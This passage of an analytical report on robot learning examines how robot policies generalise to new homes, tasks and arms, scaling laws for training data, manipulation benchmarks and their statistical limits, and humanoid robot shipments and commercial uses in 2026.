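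So the comparison is reliable, but the 56% figure is less certain, especially as a forecast for other homes. All 30 homes were rentals in one region. ifanr points out that rented homes may lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego bricks on the carpet and charging cables between the sofa cushions. Its writer would want to see robots do 10 to 12 chores with 80% to 90% success before household pilots became attractive.

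### How much of the difficulty is the home

How well the robot would have done in a home it had trained in may be more informative than the 56% result. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a policy from the previous generation, Helix 02, trained on the same task with data collected where it would be tested. ifanr reports that Helix 2.5, in the 30 unfamiliar homes, matched the older policy's success rate with half as much task data. The models differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a new home, but it suggests that the effect is no longer very large.

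Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) tested two-armed robots on wheeled bases in homes that were absent from the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, make beds and clear bedroom floors. The company trained several versions of the model on data from different numbers of environments, and another version that also used data from the test homes. Performance improved with the number of training environments, and after about 100 it nearly matched that of the version trained on data from the test homes.

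Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of data from these mobile robots, and its model relied heavily on other data. In a test where robots had to move unfamiliar kinds of objects into a drawer, the model trained on all the data succeeded 94% of the time. Without web data, success fell to 74%, mainly because the robot could not identify the objects. Leaving out recordings from stationary robots in many other homes hurt more, lowering success to 31%.

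These percentages are not comparable with Figure's because Physical Intelligence averaged scores over the steps of a job, so a robot that put away eight objects out of ten scored 80%. On full cleaning tasks, π0.5 scored 83%. If a robot had an independent 83% chance of putting away each toy, it would clear a room of 14 toys only about 7% of the time. Much of the apparent difference between a model that scores 83% and one that scores 40% comes from the scoring method.

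Both companies' results support the people who trust scaling, at least about new homes. If a robot does about as well in a stranger's house as in one it has practised in, collecting data in each customer's home would help little. The robots still fail often, but apparently they would in familiar homes too. Much of the remaining difficulty is Lee's problem of the last percent and the number of chores a robot would have to learn.

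### A blind comparison from Toyota

Companies usually design and score their own tests, and a few lucky trials can make a policy look good. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) took unusual care in comparing policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 tasks, with policies trained from scratch on one task each. The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and tens of thousands in simulation.

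The tester in each real-world trial did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and the policies ran in random order. The tester laid a reference picture over the live camera view and moved the objects until they matched, so that each policy started from the same position. Each policy attempted each real-world task 50 times. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the recorded trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

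Pretraining helped more when conditions changed. In simulation, pretrained policies fine-tuned on a task clearly beat single-task policies on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under altered conditions.

Pretraining also reduced the amount of new data needed. On five long simulated tasks absent from the pretraining data, the pretrained policies needed less than 30% of the data to do as well as policies trained from scratch. On a real robot, a pretrained policy learned to set a breakfast table from 15% of the demonstrations and did better than a single-task policy that was trained on all of them but never completed the task.

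Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy had no such advantage. It did worse than the single-task policy in three of eight comparisons on real robots, and the team found no clear difference in the other five. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the pretraining data, which may have worsened the policy's performance.

This is probably the most trustworthy evidence that broad training works, though the tests took place at laboratory workstations, not in homes. It also shows that in 2025 a pretrained policy was a better starting point for learning a job but still needed training on that job. Less than a year later, Physical Intelligence's π0.7, trained on far more data, matched specialist policies without fine-tuning, so the earlier policies may have had too little training.

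### New appliances and unfamiliar arms

π0.7 is also the best test of whether skills carry over to new tasks. Ai and colleagues first tried short jobs for which they had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones with a cloth and spinning a desk fan. The robot could often do these when simply asked.

For longer jobs with unfamiliar appliances, however, π0.7 needed a person to talk it through, as it had when cooking the sweet potato. These jobs, which included emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel, can also take up to five minutes. The robot data contained none of them, though videos of people and other laboratories' datasets included similar appliances. Earlier models did very poorly even with coaching, because they didn't follow the instructions well enough.

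The individual movements carried over better than the plan for combining them. This gives some support to predictions of a short lag, because general AI models can already do the planning.

The team's most surprising result was that π0.7 could fold shirts with a type of arm for which the team had no laundry data. Nearly all its laundry data came from small, light pairs of arms. The test used two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time.

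Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators also tried the same job. They averaged 375 hours of practice operating robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. The policy had also changed its technique. On the small robots, people tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the large arms, π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suited the arms' position better.

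The model's training data included the UR5e arms doing other jobs, such as putting a bag in a backpack, so only the combination of laundry and these arms was new. The teleoperators were also on their first attempts and would presumably have improved with practice. Even so, if the result holds for other jobs, companies could collect data with cheap, light arms and use the skills on industrial ones. Some of the old data would also still be useful for better robot bodies, which matters if, as Lee thinks, today's bodies still need a lot of improvement.

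### A shortage of 100,000 years

All these results come from much less data than language models are trained on. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time amounted to about one year. At that rate of collection, Goldberg wrote, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

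Goldberg doubts that simulation or video can soon make up for the shortage of robot training data. In a simulator, an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover the exact movement of fingers in three dimensions from a flat picture. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to get robots working on narrow jobs, and having them collect data as they work. He has a stake in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which uses it. He says the company's machines gathered 200,000 hours of data while sorting 100 million packages.

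Companies have been collecting data much faster since he wrote. Figure says people upload about 35 minutes of video to Index every second, or 2,100 years of video per year. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week. Each would need to record about four hours a week to reach that rate, which makes the claim more plausible. The table converts these amounts to years of continuous recording, at 8,766 hours a year.

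| Data | Hours | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile-robot data for π0.5 | 400 | 0.05 |
| Demonstrations used by the Toyota team | 1,700 | 0.2 |
| Xiaomi's own robot data | 7,200 | 0.8 |
| Largest robot dataset, according to Goldberg in 2025 | about 8,800 | 1 |
| Xiaomi's recordings with handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics' package sorting | 200,000 | 23 |
| One year of Index uploads at the September 2026 rate | 18 million | 2,100 |
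| YouTube | 307 million | 35,000 |
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | 877 million | 100,000 |

At the present rate, Index would take about 48 years to reach 100,000 years of video. ifanr reports that Figure plans to spend more than a billion dollars over 12 months on data and computing and to collect 100 times as much video. At that rate, Index would reach 100,000 years in less than six months, but Figure would need about nine million contributors if each kept recording the same amount as now.

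But these hours are not equally useful for training. Teleoperation records every motor command along with the camera images and what happened next, so a policy can copy it directly. Handheld grippers record the gripper's path but not the movements of a robot arm, and ordinary video records neither motor commands nor forces.

Physical Intelligence studied why its models learn from human video only after broad robot training. Models with little robot pretraining represented human and robot movements quite differently, but the representations came to overlap as the robot data became more varied. In one test, the robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons and only the human video showed how to sort them by colour, so the robot needed the video for the sorting rule but not for how to pick up an egg.

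Helix 2.5 challenges that finding, since Figure pretrained it only on Index and did the robot-specific training afterwards. A very large amount of human video may make up for the missing robot data, but it is hard to tell because the two companies used different models and methods.

The hours also differ in variety. Ambi's 23 years of data mostly involve packages, while every 1,000 hours of Index contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places, according to ifanr. Figure has to remove duplicate videos and those from people trying to cheat the payment system, so the useful part of Index is smaller than the total uploaded.

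Goldberg's comparison has its own weakness, because nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. Most robot models are pretrained on web data, so they don't have to learn what a towel is from robot data. In π0.5's tests, robots handled unfamiliar homes after training that included a few hundred hours of data from the same kind of robot. The 100,000-year figure is therefore a fair measure of how little direct experience robots have, but a poor forecast of how long robotics will take.

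### Figure's scaling law

Figure is spending so much on Index because it believes the benefits are predictable. For language models, the error in predicting text falls smoothly as training data grows, usually along a curve of this kind:

L(D) = L∞ + a·D^(−b)

D is the amount of data, L is the error, L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and a and b are constants. A developer can measure the error of a few small models, fit the curve, and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it.

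Figure looked for such a pattern by pretraining four models of the same size on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. It fine-tuned all four on the same robot data, then measured how accurately they predicted the robot's next movements in recordings they had not seen. Zhidongxi reports that the error fell steadily as the amount of pretraining data increased. It also reports that Figure used the results from the models with less data to predict the error of the model with the most, and missed by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four models.

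The prediction is impressive, but it covers only an eightfold range. The curve above has three unknowns, so if Figure used a similar formula, the three smaller models would be enough to determine the curve and only the fourth would test it. Language-model researchers have checked their curves over ranges of many thousandfold. The law may well continue to hold for Index, but these results are weak evidence that it will hold through a hundredfold expansion.

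A bigger problem is that Figure measured how accurately the policy predicted a person's movements, not whether a robot finished the chores. A policy can predict slightly better and still drop the towel, because a small error at the moment of contact matters far more than one in mid-air. Some errors are also harmless, since there are often several good ways to reach for a toy.

Xiaomi measured success directly over a similar range. In unfamiliar places, its robots succeeded 53% of the time after 2,500 hours of pretraining, 69% after 10,000 and 75% after 20,000. Success rose with data, which supports Figure's general claim, but the gains got smaller. The last doubling cut failures by about a fifth, from 31% to 25%.

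If each further doubling of the data also cut failures by a fifth, reducing the failure rate from 25% to 1% would take about 15 more doublings. That would be roughly 650 million hours, or 75,000 years, which is close to Goldberg's figure. This estimate rests on two data points from four chores and could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A larger version of Xiaomi's model also reached 79% success with the same 20,000 hours, so more data is not the only way to improve. Still, the calculation makes it doubtful that pretraining alone will produce a reliable robot. Developers will probably get the last few percent more efficiently from data on the particular job and from practice.

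### What customers still have to supply

Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, but customers still record the demonstrations themselves. The company says the problems differ from job to job. For three customers, they were an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in the scoop, and a manufactured part in the wrong position. Each such problem requires another round of demonstrations and training.

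The same models can now run very different machines. One customer, Actor, uses them to drive a wheel loader with nobody in the cab, which fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah. But Physical Intelligence expects construction, surgery and warehouse work each to need "an entire company" to adapt robots to it.

Robots can learn new tasks from modest amounts of data. When Xiaomi fine-tuned its model on four new tasks with 36 hours of data in total, the robot refilled a printer with paper in 70% of trials and loaded a washing machine in 80%. With 144 hours in total, it packed boxes successfully in every trial. Each task had only ten trials, so a robot that fails one time in four could still get a perfect score.

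At about ten hours per task, a hundred household chores would need 1,000 hours of data, a tenth of what Physical Intelligence used for π0 in 2024. If skills carry over between homes as well as Figure's and Physical Intelligence's tests suggest, a company could collect most of this data once and spread the cost over all its customers. A manufacturer with a job that exists in only one factory must pay the full cost itself. For such jobs, the price of a few days of skilled work per task will limit what robots do even after they become good at housework.

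## What manipulation benchmarks and task assessments show

Companies choose the chores, surroundings and scoring rules for their own trials, so their results are hard to compare. Benchmarks use the same tasks and rules for every developer. The best benchmark scores range from 99% on short tasks that closely resemble the training data to 12% on full-length household jobs.

### How a benchmark works

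*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), which a group of universities released in July 2026, tests robots both in simulation and in the real world. The simulated part has 42 tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as sorting objects into groups or inserting tubes into narrow holes. Developers train a policy on 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks. The other eight come with no demonstrations and require the policy to apply familiar skills to new instructions. Developers then run the policy 50 times on every task. On 12 of the tasks, half the runs add unfamiliar objects, lighting and backgrounds, with up to 25 items of clutter. The software reports both a success rate, which counts only finished tasks, and a score that gives partial credit.

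In the real-robot tests, staff run each policy ten times on each of 18 tasks, using three types of robot. They use a reference picture to restore the starting positions, as Toyota's testers did. Three people score every recording without knowing which policy it shows. To discourage cheating, the organisers also run each entry on hidden layouts and require developers to release their model and code to join the verified ranking.

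### From nearly solved to barely started

The table gives the best results on several simulated benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the robot has to do | Best success rate | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO | 40 short tasks with one arm | 99% | November 2026 |
| LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO tasks under altered conditions | 95% | November 2026 |
| RoboLab | 120 tasks at three levels of difficulty | 86% | December 2026 |
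| LIBERO-Pro | LIBERO tasks under other, harder alterations | 63% | November 2026 |
| RoboCasa365 | Everyday tasks in unfamiliar kitchens | 57% | July 2026 |
| RoboDojo | 42 varied tasks with two arms | 32% | November 2026 |
| BEHAVIOR | 50 full-length household jobs | 12% | November 2025 |

LIBERO has almost stopped being useful for comparing good policies. *TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 trials (97.6%) for a model with 0.2 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of π0. Liang and colleagues got 99.4% with CogACT2.

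Two variants of the LIBERO benchmark, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro, change details such as the camera's position, the layout of the objects or the wording of the instruction. CogACT2's success rate fell to 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 63.2% on LIBERO-Pro. Another model, OpenWAM-α, scored within a tenth of a point of CogACT2 on LIBERO but only 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus.

The drop can be much larger on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks that can be run in clean or randomly altered scenes. After training only on clean scenes, the model Fast-WAM succeeded 78% of the time in clean scenes and 2% in altered ones. When it also trained on altered scenes, it succeeded in them 92% of the time. The policies that Figure and Physical Intelligence tested in unfamiliar homes had trained on far more varied scenes, which probably explains why they coped better.

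Policies also have trouble following instructions. Liang and colleagues built a test that keeps the scene the same and changes only the instruction. None of the nine models they compared succeeded in more than 15% of runs when the instruction specified the order for stacking objects. The models seem to have learned what people usually do in such a scene and to give too little weight to the instruction.

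*RoboCasa365* (2026) describes a benchmark with 2,500 simulated kitchens for training and ten others for testing, which makes memorising scenes harder. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* raised the best result from 46.6% to 57.4% in July 2026.

RoboDojo scores have risen even faster. Xiaomi's model, published that month, raised the best score, which includes partial credit, from 13 to 20. By November a much larger model, VPP2, had reached 39, though it completed only 32% of runs. The best score thus tripled in about four months, but some of that gain probably came from developers learning how to prepare for a new test.

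BEHAVIOR is the hardest because its robots have to search several rooms, handle many objects and work for minutes without help. The winner of the 2025 contest completed 12.4% of the hidden test runs and scored 26% with partial credit, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. Five of the 18 entries never finished a job. The 2026 contest has 100 jobs and supplies 1,950 hours of demonstrations, and the organisers again rank the top entries on hidden tests (BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026)).

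### Language models that control robots

RoboLab's ranking is the most surprising. On 5 December 2026, the best VLA trailed two entries that NVIDIA, which runs the benchmark, classes as agentic language models, meaning that a language model works through the job in steps. The leader, AMP1, succeeded in 86% of 3,000 simulated runs, and the next entry reached 57%. The best VLA reached 49%, Runway's world action model, Praxis-1, reached 46%, and Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 reached 28%.

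AMP1 also did nearly as well on complex tasks (79%) as on simple ones (87%), while π0.5 fell from 30% on simple tasks to 14% on complex ones. We would expect a small drop like AMP1's from a system that is good at planning.

A language model can control a robot by writing programs for it. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid. It then attempts ten new scenes with only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

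Other evidence on this approach is mixed. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) cites two studies in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best VLAs at manipulation. But in the paper's own experiments, Claude models controlling a simulated robot often failed to understand their surroundings. Anthropic found that language models manipulated objects far better when they could call on a VLA than when they controlled the arm directly. The combination still did slightly worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

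RoboLab's result is nevertheless some of the best support so far for Binder's view that AI able to do remote work could also run machines. The main reservation is that all the runs took place in simulation, which simplifies contact and can be paused while a large model computes its next action. NVIDIA has also paused new entries while it revises the submission process.

### Why simulated scores may mislead

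Simulated camera images never look quite like real ones, simulated objects slide and bend differently, and simulated arms follow commands too precisely. The Chinese company X Square Robot tried to reduce these differences in its own benchmark by adjusting the simulated arms until their paths matched those of the real arms to within millimetres. Its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, which means the simulated scores account for about 70% of the variation in the real ones. That is enough to distinguish a strong policy from a weak one, but not to rank two similar policies.

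Simulated and real success rates can also differ even when they are highly correlated. The correlation would be perfect if every policy succeeded exactly half as often on a real robot as in the simulator. RoboDojo can't show how large the difference is, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose different tasks for its simulated and real parts.

A simulated scene can be repeated exactly, so developers can tune a policy to it, and in the extreme case the policy memorises the test scenes. X Square Robot therefore collects its training data in one setting and tests policies in others. The best of the four policies it tested succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

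RoboArena avoids simulation by having volunteers run pairs of policies on real robots and judge which did better. Like chess federations, it turns the results into Elo ratings. In the standard version, the probability that policy A beats policy B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points means A should win about three comparisons out of four. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this kind of tournament because it needs relatively few expensive trials and varied tasks from many people make it harder to tune a policy to the test.

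Elo ratings compare policies with one another and do not measure how often each succeeds. A policy can win most of its comparisons by failing less badly than the others, so a high rating does not mean it can clear a table. NVIDIA says RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, but this shows only that the two benchmarks rank policies in a similar order.

Real-world tests can also be gamed. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to judge policies for RoboArena often failed to complete their assigned evaluations. A team could leave comparisons unfinished when its own policy was losing.

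### Why 20 trials prove little

Real trials are slow because someone has to put everything back after each one. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, write that researchers usually run fewer than 15 per task. The 95% margin of error on a success rate is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the margin of error is 22 percentage points, so its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. NVIDIA calculates that a robot with a 90% success rate over 70 trials has a true rate between 80.5% and 95.9%. After 1,030 trials, the range is still almost four points wide, from 88.0% to 91.8%.

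Comparing two policies is harder because both results are uncertain. If each has 20 trials and succeeds about half the time, the margin of error on the difference is 31 percentage points. A tester would need nearly 400 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. At five minutes per trial, testing both policies on a single task would take about 64 hours.

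In August 2026, Lou, Jing and colleagues (*LM-X*) reported a small test of their own model against NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, on seven real tasks with four kinds of robot. LM-X averaged 73.5% and GR00T 50.7%. LM-X did better on five tasks, equally well on one and worse on one.

If each model had only ten trials per task, the margin of error on the 23-point difference would be about 16 points, so LM-X would still be clearly better on these seven tasks overall. But the margin for any single task would be more than 40 points, too wide to show which model was better unless the difference was even larger.

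It is also uncertain whether LM-X would win on other tasks. If the two models were equally likely to win each task, one or the other would still win at least five of the six untied tasks about 22% of the time. A team that tests its own model may also put more effort into preparing it than the rival model. The results are good evidence that LM-X is better at these seven tasks, but weaker evidence that it is the better general model.

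Liao and colleagues suggest choosing trials more carefully. They ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks, varying the position of an object, the height of the table and the camera's viewpoint. They then tested a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next arrangement for the information it should add. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with picking arrangements at random. It also shows where a policy fails, which is more useful to a developer than an average. Earlier studies they cite found that changes in camera viewpoint and starting positions usually cause more trouble than changes in lighting or background.

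### The Robot Olympics

Benjie Holson's Robot Olympics is a list of household tasks divided into five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Physical Intelligence attempted them with a model based on π0.6. The company did not choose the tasks, which is an advantage over most company demonstrations.

| Event | Hardest task completed | Medal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
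| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out | Silver |
| Tools | Use a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Pick up mock dog mess with a bag | Silver |
| Wet hands | Clean a greasy pan with a sponge and water | Gold |

The robot could not complete the other two gold tasks because of its body. It had to turn a dress shirt the right way out, but its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. It could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Both failures support Lee's complaint about robot hands, although a narrower gripper might solve the first.

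"Completed" here means the robot succeeded at least some of the time. The average success rate was 52%, and the robots got through 72% of the steps on average. Holson told Scientific American that the training used hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations of a task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of this data.

Physical Intelligence trained an ordinary vision-language network, which had no earlier robot training, on the same data. That network completed none of the tasks and an average of 9% of the steps. The company's own model had clearly learned something from earlier robot data that carried over to tasks with socks and greasy pans. The results don't show that this model could use a different key in a different lock, because the company had trained it separately for each task.

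Public contests can test robots under less favourable conditions. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) describes a household event in a Beijing apartment in August, where robots from 38 teams had to tidy a living room, fold clothes and do laundry. The organisers interrupted the chores with a parcel delivery to see whether the robot could stop, bring in the parcel and resume its work. If a person intervened, the whole run counted as remote-controlled and received half weight.

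### Epoch AI's grades

Benchmark scores don't directly show whether a robot is ready for a job. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed 14 practical tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. They looked for the best robot of any shape at each task and considered its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new places and objects.

| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
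| Production | In commercial use, with proven value | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Pilot | In real use, but within narrow limits | Food delivery; carrying a person through a large building |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the required abilities work in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits | Separate skills work, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
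| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Warehouse picking received the top grade because robots already do it commercially. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability exceeds 99% and may reach 99.9%. The job suits robots because a warehouse changes little from day to day, its owner can arrange it to suit the robot, and the robot can request help with an awkward item.

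Robotic food delivery is at the pilot stage because robots serve real customers only in small zones of a few cities. Wheeled delivery robots also occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

Physical Intelligence reported 95% success folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. Its robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Rivière and Denain did not grade laundry higher because robots in commercial use folded only uniform items such as towels and napkins.

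Robots had significant limits in kitchen cleaning because no single robot could load the dishwasher, put things away and also wipe the surfaces. Nobody had tested whether robots could cope with a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food. Robotic furniture assembly was at an early stage. The closest demonstration used only one type of plank, and a person put in all the screws.

Only one of the 11 tasks that consist mainly of handling objects, warehouse picking, had reached commercial use, compared with all three navigation tasks. Rivière and Denain explain that handling requires more precision, since an error of ten centimetres is harmless when a robot crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They think the main obstacle is getting skills to carry over to new objects and places, which few demonstrations had tested. In the demonstrations with keys, for instance, the robot turned the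 key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. They consider speed a lesser obstacle, even though the robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, because a household robot can work while its owner is out.

The grades are judgments based largely on companies' own claims and videos, and they depend on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. For example, plugging cables into the outside of a computer would have earned a higher grade than connecting them inside a cramped case. But the written definitions let readers check the grades against later results.

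The grade for cooking is the most likely to have changed. Rivière and Denain wanted a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and no robot had tried. Two months later, π0.7 cooked a sweet potato with coaching but no demonstrations, and by October some of Physical Intelligence's customers had robots cooking. These results might justify raising the grade to "significant limits", but cooking a sweet potato requires no chopping and leaves plenty of time to correct mistakes.

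The package-sorting grade may have been too low when it was assigned. Rivière and Denain based it on a Figure humanoid and knew of no real deployment, but Goldberg had already reported that Ambi Robotics' machines had sorted 100 million packages. Epoch's task is somewhat broader than sorting alone, since the robot must also turn packages and flatten soft ones so that a scanner can read them.

Figure's trial in 30 homes gives much better evidence that bedroom-tidying skills carry over between homes than Rivière and Denain had in February. It probably doesn't raise the bedroom grade, because a pilot grade requires real use and the robot made the bed successfully in only two-thirds of its attempts.

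## Humanoid robots: how many are made and what work they do

Rivière and Denain reserved their two highest grades for robots in real use. Companies now ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year, including some with two arms and a torso on a wheeled base. Most buyers want them for shows, teaching, research or collecting training data. In the first half of 2026, fewer than one in five went to a factory or warehouse, and the companies that put them there have published little about how well they work.

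### Shipments and makers

The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 from July to September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Shipments in that quarter alone roughly matched the firm's figure of about 16,000 installations for all of 2025 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

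Other counts differ a good deal. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped, while Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. A third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, according to 胡's *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance said that Chinese makers alone had shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts probably differ partly because they define humanoids differently, and many rely on what companies report. But the three research firms agree that shipments grew at least 3.7-fold in a year.

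Nearly all the large makers are Chinese. The table combines Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year with the third-quarter shares in Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). The third-quarter numbers are estimates, calculated by multiplying each share by 16,000 robots.

| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Main customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
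| AgiBot | 9,700 | 4,600 (28.8%) | Theme parks, shops, data collection, some factories |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 4,200 (26.1%) | Laboratories, schools, entertainment |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 | 3,200 (19.8%) | Car and electronics factories, reception desks |
| Booster Robotics | under 650 | 850 (5.3%) | Developers, schools, robot competitions |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | 800 (5.0%) | Shops and pharmacies |

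American companies make far fewer humanoids than the leading Chinese companies. The research firm Omdia estimates that Figure, Tesla and Agility Robotics each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 that year, Fortune (2026) reported.

Makers' targets are a poor guide to what they will ship. In July, AgiBot said it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, it had shipped about 14,300 humanoids by the end of September. To reach 40,000 with humanoids alone, it would have to ship more than 25,000 in the fourth quarter, which is more than the whole industry shipped in the third quarter.

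Zhan Kun, who runs AgiBot's supply chain, told China Daily in July that the main limit on adoption was finding more jobs in which the robots made commercial sense. AgiBot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots and only six months to build the next 10,000. Its experience is some evidence for Binder's view that companies can expand production quickly once a robot is worth buying. It also suggests that most employers don't yet think the robots are worth buying.

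### Who buys them

More than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to shows, research and data production, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). About 19% went to guiding visitors and serving customers, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing, warehouses and logistics together received about 4,000 robots in those six months. By comparison, factories installed 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, and about 4.66 million were in service worldwide.

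IDC divides the market differently but gets a similar result. Research and teaching, performances, and government data centres took 83.8% of shipments in 2025 and 69% in the first half of 2026. By contrast, Smart Analytics Global's summary puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to TechNode (2026). The difference may come from the word "commercial", which covers renting out a dancing robot or putting one in a shop doorway. The figure therefore doesn't show that most humanoids do production work.

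"Data production" means teleoperating robots to record training data. China's local governments and state-owned companies support much of this work, and IDC names government data centres as an important destination for new robots. These robots are useful to developers, but people control them, and the purchases pay off only if later robots can work without an operator. This demand could fall quickly if developers learned to train policies mostly from video of people, as Figure hopes to.

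Many of the robots are also too small to do an adult's manual job. Unitree's G1 and AgiBot's X series, which Counterpoint calls the workhorses of shows and research, are much smaller than a person. Unitree lists its cheapest humanoid at $4,900, the G1 at $13,500 and the larger H2 at $29,900, before tax and shipping. In the first nine months of 2026 the company made a profit of 387 million yuan (about $58 million) on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). A humanoid industry can therefore be profitable before its robots replace much labour.

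Investors have become more cautious. Modern Robotics cites a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin that monthly investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October. The research firm GGII expects at least 15% of China's humanoid makers to fail or be bought within three years.

### Theme parks and shops

Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that deal with the public. AgiBot's largest project is at Chimelong Spaceship Park in southern China, where more than 300 of its robots began regular work on 24 September. They work eight hours a day, performing, guiding visitors, playing table tennis and serving at retail stations, according to 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%* (2026). AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 there by year-end. It has also put 100 robots in the shops of a Chinese retail chain, where some spend more than ten hours a day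 greeting customers, describing products and showing people around.

These hours suggest that the robots can stand, walk and talk for a full working day. They are weaker evidence of manipulation skill, because a guide can do its job without picking anything up, and visitors may enjoy watching a robot make a mistake. AgiBot's account doesn't include how often the robots broke down, how often staff stepped in, or which acts follow a script.

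Galbot's pharmacy robots do handle goods. The company says it has deployed more than 1,200 robots, some of them in about 200 shops across nearly 50 Chinese cities. Counterpoint says Galbot's pharmacy work with the delivery company Meituan has moved from pilots to routine operation. The task suits a robot because the boxes are rigid, light and kept on known shelves. At night a shop may get only a few orders an hour, so a robot that needs 40 seconds per item can still be worth having.

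### AgiBot and UBTECH in factories

AgiBot's clearest factory test took place from 23 to 28 June 2026 at Longcheer Technology, which makes tablets in Nanchang. Eight robots loaded, unloaded and moved parts around the clock. AgiBot says they placed parts to within a millimetre and told good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate.

If all eight ran for the full six days, they worked 1,152 robot-hours, which is a serious trial. But the 100% figure is for sorting good products from bad, which conventional cameras have long done well, and not for picking up and placing them. AgiBot gave China Daily no figures for dropped parts, stoppages, human help or speed compared with a worker. Its executives say the first workstation took about four months to set up, while each copy took one or two weeks. As with Physical Intelligence's models, most of the effort goes into preparing for a new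 job.

AgiBot's president for Europe and the Americas says more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories. He published no data on what they produce.

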